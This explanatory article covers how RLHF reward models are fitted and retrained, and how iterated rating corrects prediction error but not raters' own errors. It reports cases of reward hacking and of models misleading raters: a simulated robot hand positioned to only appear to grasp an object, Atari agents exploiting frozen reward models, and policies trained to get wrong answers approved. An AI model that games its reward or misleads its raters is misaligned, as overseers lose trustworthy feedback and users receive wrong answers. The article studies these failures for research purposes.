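# Human raters revising reward models during training, and models learning to mislead those raters

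## How human ratings become a reward, and what retraining can correct

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, called the policy, on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but developers cannot write down as a rule, such as the usefulness of a summary or the tact of a reply. People compare outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the policy to produce outputs that score well on those predictions.

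Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was in use before ChatGPT made it famous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players, with people choosing between video clips one or two seconds long. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, as Lambert (2025) describes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check sets the reward, for example by testing whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. RLHF covers style and preferences that are hard to quantify. People's approval matters most there, because there is no answer key to check against.

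### From comparisons to a score

The loop usually starts with a rater choosing the better of two outputs sampled from the policy for the same prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked raters to compare outputs instead. Their raters picked the best of four, which gave more information for each prompt read than a choice between two.

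A reward model has to turn these choices into a score for a single output. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ to prompt $x$, and exp is the exponential function. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if $y_1$ scores one point higher, and 95% if $y_1$ scores three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

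Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to lower its average loss over the recorded choices. The loss for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the output the rater chose. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability was 90% and 2.3 when it was 10%, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

Under the formula, a rater almost never picks the lower-scored option when the score gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought people err more often than that, so they built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Raters also disagree with one another. When choosing among four summaries, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 46% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human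 Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The fitted score approximates how often a population of raters would choose each option, which is how *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the aim of reward learning. It does not record any rater's considered judgment. More ratings from the same pool bring the reward model closer to that pool's habits, good and bad.

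### From a score to a policy

Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people can supply. In the 2017 experiments, raters saw less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest. When the policy is a language model, it writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

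Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever text scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Training maximises $R(x,y)$. Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces $y$ in reply to $x$, and $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a reference model, usually the policy before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce an output, the penalty on that output is $2.3\beta$. The average of $\log(\pi/\rho)$ over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's.

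Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to preserve variety, keep text coherent, and keep the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is valid. They also state the exact optimum, in which each output's probability is proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. An output that the reward model overrates therefore gets the same boost as one that deserves that score. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change is good or bad. Developers often set it low. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and remarked that it might be unnecessary.

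After one pass through these steps, the reward model has learned from the old policy's outputs, but the new policy produces different ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how the reward model must then score text unlike anything in its training data. Bai and colleagues found their reward models least reliable among the highest-scoring outputs, where the models had the fewest examples, and training pushes the policy towards those outputs. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

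The usual remedy is iterated RLHF. Developers sample pairs of outputs from the latest policy, collect fresh ratings, retrain the reward model (typically on old and new ratings together) and train the policy again. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week, and Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times within a single run. The argument for iterating is that a fixed set of ratings can inform the reward model only about the kinds of output it contains. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) cites this limit as the reason to refine the reward model and policy together as new ratings come in.

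### Three rewards and two gaps

How much retraining can correct depends on what "reward" means. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the word.

The true reward, written $R^*$, is what the developers want, such as whether a program works. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, so it is too expensive to use at scale. The human reward, R-human, is the rating that people give under working conditions, with minutes to spend and ordinary shortcuts of attention. The training reward, R-train, is the automatic score that the policy is optimised against, usually the reward model's. (The symbols vary between papers. Wolf and colleagues write $R^*$ for a large model that supplies labels in place of people, which corresponds to the human reward here.)

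Put all three on one scale, say from 0 to 1, and the error in the training reward splits in two:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R^* = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{human}}) + (R_{\text{human}} - R^*)$$

This split is purely algebraic, but new ratings reduce only the first term. That term is the reward model's error in predicting what raters would say, and it shrinks when raters judge the output and their answer is added to the data. The second term is the raters' own error, which a fresh rating reproduces. The reward model learns the raters' weaknesses from their ratings and carries them into training.

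Bai and colleagues give a small example of the second term. They told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful and that they should reward only honest answers, but the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which a click would have revealed. A reward model that learned to score such links highly would be predicting its raters' preferences correctly.

In other cases, a bad score isn't enough to identify the error that produced it. Bai and colleagues wrote a pair of test answers about American presidential elections, one admitting ignorance and the other fluent but wrong about the number of electors. Their reward models strongly preferred the wrong one. The team suspected that the reward models had erred because they had trained only on text written by models, while people had written this pair. They may be right, and showing the pair to the raters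 would test their explanation. If the raters also prefer the fluent answer, collecting more such ratings will only reinforce the mistake.

A test that uses the same raters therefore cannot detect the second gap. Ziegler and colleagues called such testing "perilous" because it can show that the policy fits the raters' judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what the developers care about.

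### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. A policy can answer questions in three ways. Strategy A gives careful, plain answers, and Strategy B gives polished arguments. Strategy C gives filler that never answers the question but contains features the first reward model overrates. For simplicity, each score is an approval rate between 0 and 1, and the first reward model already predicts the scores for A and B correctly.

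| Strategy | Right answers | Raters approve when right | Raters approve when wrong | Overall approval | First reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful, plain | 60% | 85% | 35% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B: polished argument | 40% | 90% | 70% | 78% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C: filler | 0% | – | 20% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Overall approval for A is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.65. For B, it is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.78.

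The first round of training picks C, which has the highest score. Raters then see C's filler and mostly reject it. The retrained reward model lowers C's score to 0.20, and training no longer picks it. So far, the loop has worked as intended. Bad prediction accounted for 0.70 of C's total error of 0.90, and retraining removed that part.

The next round picks B. The reward model now predicts the raters perfectly, so the first gap is zero, but B's score still exceeds its accuracy by 0.38. A developer who had started from A and watched only approval would see it rise from 65% to 78%. Meanwhile, accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 40%, and the share of wrong answers that raters pass would have risen from 35% to 70%.

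Collecting more ratings only makes the wrong choice more certain. With 100 ratings of each strategy, A would come out ahead of B by chance about one time in fifty, and with 1,000 of each, practically never.

The KL penalty does not reliably fix this outcome either. Suppose the policy starts out using A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. With a weak penalty ($\beta$ = 0.02), the optimum formula puts 98% on C in the first round and 98% on B after retraining. With a stronger penalty ($\beta$ = 0.1), the policy after retraining is 73% A and 27% B. This is better only because the policy started near A. If it had started near B, the same penalty would have helped keep it there.

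A change in the raters' judgement can reverse the choice. If more time, better tools or an answer key cut their approval of B's wrong answers from 70% to below about 48%, and nothing else changed, A would score higher and training would select it.

The example also shows that the second gap can change during training. The raters applied the same habits throughout, but their average error grew from 0.05 at A to 0.38 at B because training moved the policy to outputs that raters with those habits judge badly. Raters who look accurate on an untrained model's answers may therefore be much less accurate on the answers a model gives after being trained for their approval. Whether real raters and models behave this way is an empirical question, and the 70% here is not evidence either way.

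### Three senses of "misleading"

It is natural to call strategy B misleading, but the word can make three claims of very different strength.

In the weakest sense, an output misleads if it leaves people with a false belief, even if it is an honest mistake. In a rating experiment, experimenters who know the right answers can show this directly by comparing them with what people approved.

A stronger claim is that training selected the outputs because they produce false beliefs. On this account, wrong answers that won approval earned reward and so became more common. Ratings of a single finished model cannot establish this, since the model may have been just as persuasive before training. To separate the effect of a flawed reward from the effect of training itself, researchers need to compare the same policy before and after training, and preferably also compare it with a control trained on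 the true reward. Wen and colleagues made both comparisons, and the control misled people far less often when it was wrong.

The strongest claim is that the model intends to deceive, meaning that it represents an answer as false and gives it in order to be believed. Ratings alone cannot show this, because a policy could receive the same pattern of approvals with or without that intent. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent whatever produced them, so it does not require the policy to represent a rater's beliefs. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internal states or whether its answers change when it has reason to expect a checker who has the correct answers.

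In Wen and colleagues' term "unintended sophistry", "unintended" means that the developers used an ordinary training set-up and did not set out to produce a misleading model. The term describes what training selected for and implies nothing about what the model intends.

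## Training runs in which people kept rating new behaviour

New ratings can correct a reward model's mistakes in predicting how raters would judge a behaviour. Researchers first tested this in video games and robot simulations, where a score that raters don't control measures how well the policy performs. Later runs trained models to write summaries or act as chat assistants, and the raters usually judged the results as well as supplying the training signal. These runs date from 2017 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are best read as a history of the method.

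### Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a sentence or two about each task and showed them pairs of clips. For the Atari games, the contractors first had to play for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in it. They could also call a tie or answer "can't tell", in which case the team discarded the pair. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole run took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

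The team trained three reward models on different samples of the ratings, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This method was crude, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

Timing mattered too. In the Atari runs the contractors first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained player. After that, new ratings arrived at a rate roughly proportional to

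$$\frac{5}{T+5}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames played so far, in millions. The rate halves after 5 million frames and falls to a tenth after 45 million. The schedule gave the policy a usable reward model early on and left some ratings for behaviour that only appeared later. The Atari reward model also trained on just the latest 3,000 ratings, so that old clips could not swamp new ones.

This worked fairly well, as measured by the true reward. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots mostly scored close to robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because a clip of a second or two is hard to judge in that game. The team did only one human-rated run per task, so small differences between tasks mean little.

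Christiano and colleagues tested whether the later ratings mattered by comparing their usual method with a version that collected roughly the same number of ratings, all at the start. The start-only version did badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same moves. They explain that the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. A plausible reason is that an untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips contain many examples of losing and few of winning.

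The ratings in that comparison came from a program rather than people, and it always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Because the ratings contained no mistakes, the failure came entirely from the reward model's predictions. The comparison therefore isolated the prediction error that retraining is supposed to correct, and retraining did correct much of it. It doesn't show what happens when the raters themselves are wrong.

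In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on an expert's recorded play and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They then took the reward model from a successful run, which had learned from a full run's worth of ratings, and froze it so that it no longer learned from new ones. They trained a new agent from scratch against this frozen model.

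The new agent, trained with a frozen reward model, did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than an agent whose reward model kept learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the frozen model rewarded too highly. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to timing. Their reward models' predictions matched the game score closely over 1,000 steps of play but less closely over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

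Live ratings deal with this because once a trick becomes common in the agent's play, clips of it start reaching the rater, who marks them down. The team still saw temporary dips in the live runs, especially when the ratings contained errors, but found lasting exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. It concluded that keeping a human in the loop "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games".

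The experiment doesn't fully justify the word "human". Most of the team's ratings came from a program that read the game score. The frozen reward models also seem to have come from runs rated by the program, because the team froze the best of several runs per game and had only one human-rated run for each. The result supports a narrower claim, that an *accurate* rater who keeps rating can stop a policy from exploiting its reward model.

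### Raters who kept rating and still steered the agent wrong

In the same project, human contractors also rated clips throughout training, catching up on new ones about every six hours. Their ratings worked about as well as the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit after the restart. The raters also made accidental errors, at a rate Ibarz and colleagues put at 5 to 10%. These errors did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

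The raters favoured slightly different play from what the game score rewarded. A shortage of fresh ratings did not cause this, and more ratings would have trained the model more thoroughly on the raters' preferences. Disliking death is a reasonable view of how to play, but the researchers had chosen the game score as their standard, and they could see the divergence only because that score existed.

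OpenAI's public account of the work with Christiano, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a better-known case. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The method kept collecting comparisons during training, so evaluators could have corrected the behaviour, but they saw the scene only from that angle and approved.

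OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. More ratings from the same viewpoint would only have confirmed the error. The example is only an illustration, because the post gives a short animation and a few sentences and doesn't report how often the trick appeared or how reliably the lines prevented it. It also isn't evidence of an intent to deceive.

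Raters can also notice a problem but have no way to act on it. During one of the text experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters an equivalent of the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the line.

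### Summaries that copied their source

Ziegler and colleagues were the first in this line of work to compare fresh ratings with old ones using real people and written text. In the "online" version, raters kept judging the current policy's outputs as it trained, while in the "offline" version they judged only the original model's outputs.

Collecting ratings during training (online) rather than beforehand (offline) made little or no difference for simple matters of style. The policy had to continue a passage from a novel in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way, and after 5,000 comparisons raters split 50–50 between the two versions on cheerfulness and 48–52 on description. For summaries, where each version was trained on 60,000 ratings, raters preferred the online version 65% of the time on news articles. For Reddit posts the results table gives 64%, but the paper's introduction gives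 71%. The offline version's summaries were also often inaccurate.

The 64–36 result is decent evidence for fresh ratings, but it is weaker than it looks because runs varied a good deal and repeating them with people was expensive. In the same set of tests, doubling the training data from 30,000 to 60,000 ratings appeared to do harm, with raters preferring the model trained on fewer ratings by 60 to 40 on Reddit posts.

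The online summariser's problem was that it mostly chose sentences to copy from the source. Ziegler and colleagues found that it copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Its raters preferred its output to summaries written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. They liked a trivial baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text even more than the trained model.

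The team thought two explanations for the copying had some merit. The first, fairly innocent one is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the original model was usually right when it copied and usually wrong when it paraphrased. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, the copying model was accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 in each for the original model.

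The second explanation is that raters treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. This would have let them work fast. It would also explain why they preferred copied text so strongly to good summaries by human writers, which the first explanation does not. Either way, the raters' standard had drifted from the one the researchers had in mind. The case falls short of deception, because readers of these summaries would mostly have formed true beliefs.

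Collecting ratings live made the drift harder to catch. The rating company, Scale AI, screened its workers by slipping in test comparisons with known answers. It had built these from the original model's outputs, so as the policy changed, the test items began to look different from the real ones. And because ratings flowed straight into training, a poor rater's answers might already have shaped the reward model by the time anyone noticed. The researchers decided that live collection had made their work too difficult, and recommended collecting ratings in separate batches, which would leave time to check each batch before training on it. In its next summarisation project, OpenAI also put more effort into rating quality and relied on a few hired contractors, according to a forum summary titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

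### Weekly rounds for chat assistants

Bai and colleagues used the batched approach at a much larger scale to train chat assistants. They updated their models about once a week for roughly five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons of outputs from the newly trained policies. They already had 44,000 comparisons of an early model's answers, and 52,000 more from a system that generated several answers (usually 16) and showed the rater the one its reward model scored highest.

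Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained with the new data. But those assistants were trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so for a fairer test the team trained two policies with identical settings on datasets of equal size. One dataset held only the early comparisons, and the other mixed the three sources in equal parts. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

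This is the best evidence from a chat assistant that newer ratings are worth more than additional old ones. It is unclear which of the newer ratings caused the improvement, since ratings of better outputs made up two thirds of the mixture and only half of those came from the weekly rounds. Improvement was also measured by the preferences of crowdworkers, the same kind of people who had supplied the ratings.

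Retraining did not make the reward model reliable on high-scoring answers. The final version, trained on all the data, correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the early comparisons, 70% on the best-of-several outputs and 67% on outputs from the weekly rounds. Accuracy also fell as the team restricted its tests to pairs in which both answers scored highly. Some decline is expected because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. But even in the weekly rounds, crowdworkers' ratings of new policies did not match the improvement the reward model had predicted.

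The team also found that a second reward model can help detect overoptimisation without any new ratings. It split its older ratings in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train a policy and the other to grade it. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The team acknowledged that, because both halves came from the same raters, this method would miss any habit that all the raters shared.

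Bai and colleagues also had a problem with the question they asked raters. To collect data on harmful behaviour, they asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The resulting data contained plenty of replies to avoid but hardly any thoughtful refusals, and collecting more of it would not have filled that gap. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to ask raters for the best reply in future.

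For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta also collected ratings in weekly batches, but on a far larger scale. They gathered over 1.4 million comparisons and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The team's rule was to collect ratings of the latest model before starting each new round of tuning.

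Each round gave the team a better reward model, and the team reports progressively better chat models as a result. The amount of data, the choice of training samples and eventually the training algorithm also changed along the way, so the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of fresh ratings. The third version, trained only on the second version's outputs, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best outputs from all earlier versions fixed that, so newer data alone was not always enough.

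The Meta results also help to explain why later rounds are harder. The helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on 80.7% of pairs where the annotator thought one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of pairs where the annotator saw almost no difference, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs. These figures group pairs by how different the answers seemed to the annotator, so they measure something different from Bai and colleagues' test on high-scoring answers. If better policies produce answers that are closer in quality, each new rating will carry less information than the last.

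*Llama 2* argues that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly makes the chat model better. This holds if "better" means preferred by annotators.

### How the experiments measured success

The comparisons differ in two respects that matter here: who did the rating, and who or what judged the outcome.

| Experiment | What it compared | Who rated | What judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
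| Christiano and colleagues | Ratings throughout training or only at the start | A program | True reward from the game or simulator |
| Ibarz and colleagues | A live or a frozen reward model | Apparently a program | Game score |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Human or simulated raters, both live | People and a program | Game score |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Online or offline ratings of text | People | Raters, and word overlap with reference texts |
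| Bai and colleagues | Early ratings or a mixture of early and newer ones | People | Crowdworkers |

None of these experiments combined human raters, a comparison of fresh and old ratings, and a record of the right answers. A program appears to have done the rating in the experiments that compared fresh ratings with old ones and had an independent score. When people did the rating, the results were judged mainly by more people of the same kind. Most of the text experiments would have recorded an improvement if a policy had become better at getting wrong answers past its raters.

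There are partial exceptions. Word overlap with reference summaries also favoured Ziegler and colleagues' online model on news articles, but the team warned that the gap might be largely noise, and a summary can share many words with a good one and still be false. The team also checked 30 summaries per model for accuracy, but left out the offline model. Bai and colleagues tested their assistants on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and found that RLHF improved the larger models' results. This is reassuring about RLHF in general, but the models tested had trained only on the older ratings, so the result doesn't show whether weekly rounds made the assistant more or less truthful.

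Crowdworkers preferred Bai and colleagues' assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time. This could mean that the assistant was very good, or that the crowdworkers rewarded something other than quality, as Ziegler's raters apparently had when they preferred copied sentences to human summaries. Bai's team advised caution in interpreting the figure, and had not expected its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking.

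### From weekly rounds to current practice

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated human rating as effective but slow and expensive. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a study of agents that carry out spoken or written requests, people asked a simulated agent to build various kinds of towers, and the team collected 55,000 episodes for the first round alone. The team completed two rounds on this single task, called the result a proof of concept, and left open how best to alternate training with new human feedback.

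*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta was still collecting new ratings during training. In every round, annotators compared answers from the latest models, and the team made the prompts harder as the models improved. Annotators could also rewrite the answer they had chosen or tell the model how to improve it, which gives developers more information than a choice between two flawed answers. The team discarded pairs that annotators found too similar. The Llama 2 reward model had done little better than chance on such pairs.

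By then, the team trained the reward model on all the ratings it had collected so far, but trained the policy mainly on the latest batches. For the policy it used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy using the raters' comparisons without a reward model scoring each new output. The raters' choices, including their errors, therefore affect the policy more directly.

Developers have since given part of the work to the automatic checks that Lambert describes. A sound check removes rater error on the questions it can settle. Meta's practice in 2024 does not show how often the developers of 2026 models still collect new comparisons from people, or how much of that judging they have handed to other AI models.

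## Simulated raters: what retraining repairs and when it fails

Real raters are slow and expensive, and most of the text experiments that used them had no independent measure of quality. Researchers can avoid both problems by replacing the raters with a large, fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels, and a policy trains against the proxy. The gold model then scores the policy's outputs, and researchers treat its scores as the outputs' true quality. Because the simulated rater is right by definition, these experiments can study only the first of the two gaps, the reward model's error in predicting its raters.

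### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how that error grows as a policy trains. Fitting a curve took many measurements, and each would have needed many human labels, so they used a gold model instead, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most were trained on 90,000 comparisons in which the gold model always chose the output it scored higher.

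The team optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

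Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ is the gain in gold score since the start. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ describes how fast the benefit wears off (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty's coefficient). Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The curves imply that with best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

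Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that the formula still held. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data changed nothing.

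A KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance. It worked like stopping training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on its settings. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, but the team tried only two sizes.

Later work has extended the curve to other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly as

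$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. On this law, a policy that has used up what its ratings can support gains nothing by moving further, and extra ratings raise the ceiling very slowly. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would raise it by about 41%.

### A prediction for repeated rounds

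Gao and colleagues ran no iterated experiment, but they worked out what their formula implies for one. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each step. Each round then adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$ to the gold score, and the $k$ rounds together give

$$R(d) = d\left(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\right)$$

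Iterating therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final score. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single run peaks at a gain of 1.4 and has lost all of it by $d = 7.4$. If the policy covers that distance in two rounds, it ends with a gain of 2.6. Three rounds give 4.1 and four give 5.1, so each extra round helps less than the one before.

The prediction also implies that retraining leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged, because that term doesn't depend on $k$. Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to two forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The first form comes from noise. If a proxy score is the true score plus random error, selecting high scores partly selects lucky errors, so the true score rises less than the proxy score does. Under simple assumptions, this can slow progress but can't reverse it.

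The second form arises when outputs differ from those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better among the outputs it learned from, but stop being better beyond a certain length. The team thinks this form explains most of the fall in the gold score and most of $\beta$. Fresh ratings address this form.

All of this assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. The team left both assumptions for others to check.

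### Four rounds and three design choices

Wolf and colleagues ran the iterated experiment. Each round of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The new comparisons join, or replace, those from earlier rounds.
4. A new proxy reward model, always starting from the same checkpoint, trains on the resulting set.
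5. The new proxy, alone or combined with earlier ones, becomes the training reward.
6. The policy goes back to a chosen starting point and trains against that reward for 6,000 steps.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 each involve a choice, and the team compared several options for each.

| Choice | Options compared | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Which ratings train the reward model | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds pooled |
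| Which reward model scores the policy | The latest; the mean or the minimum score of all so far; a single model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts each round | The original policy; the last round's policy; a blend of old and new weights | The original policy |

The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the proxies, compared with 7 billion in the gold model. The team ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They used four seeds for one configuration, which used only the latest ratings and reward model and restarted from the original policy.

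Retraining considerably reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence with every way of combining ratings, provided that the policy restarted from the original each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design the team chose.

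Average scores don't show all of the remaining problem, because errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, most sharply in the first round.

The flattening gains look like the $\log k$ in the earlier prediction, but the experiment doesn't test that formula. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, while the most robust policies here started over each round. It also assumes that $\beta$ is constant, but pooling had quadrupled the reward model's data by the fourth round, which should have reduced $\beta$.

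#### Fresh ratings or simply more ratings?

Pooling all past ratings gave the best results, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and less of it from old ratings keeping the reward model from losing what it learned in earlier rounds. The fixed-size sample also mixed old and new ratings but kept the total constant, and it did only slightly better than the latest round alone.

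Fresh ratings also mattered. Training the reward model on only the latest ratings gave a much better result in round four than in round one, even though it had no more data and the policy started from the same place. This comparison is cleaner than any of those with human raters and text, although it comes from the configuration with four seeds.

The first round may have been unusually easy to improve on because it used only a thousand comparisons, fewer than the 2022 reward models needed to start learning much. That threshold may not apply here, since the two set-ups differ, but a team that starts with a well-trained reward model would probably gain less from a second round.

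Combining reward models did not work as well as pooling ratings when the proxies had 70 million parameters. At 160 million, taking the mean or the minimum of all past reward models' scores came close to the pooled result by the fourth round. But policy training requires more computation when several models score every output.

#### Policies that could not recover

Starting each round from the previous round's policy saves computation, but it performed poorly. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and in the third and fourth its average gold score never rose above zero, even though its reward model kept receiving new ratings. A policy that trained on ratings sampled in the same way, but restarted from the original policy each round, improved every round.

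Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy. Long training had narrowed the range of answers that the policy produced, and if a policy rarely produces good answers, reinforcement learning has little to reward. Blending the old and new weights worked better, and results improved on average from round to round, but it couldn't fix the runs that had overoptimised badly. So a better reward model may come too late to help a policy that has already overoptimised badly.

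Restarting discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds, so the policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows. The blended policies did better with the larger reward model, and the team suspects that they could eventually catch up.

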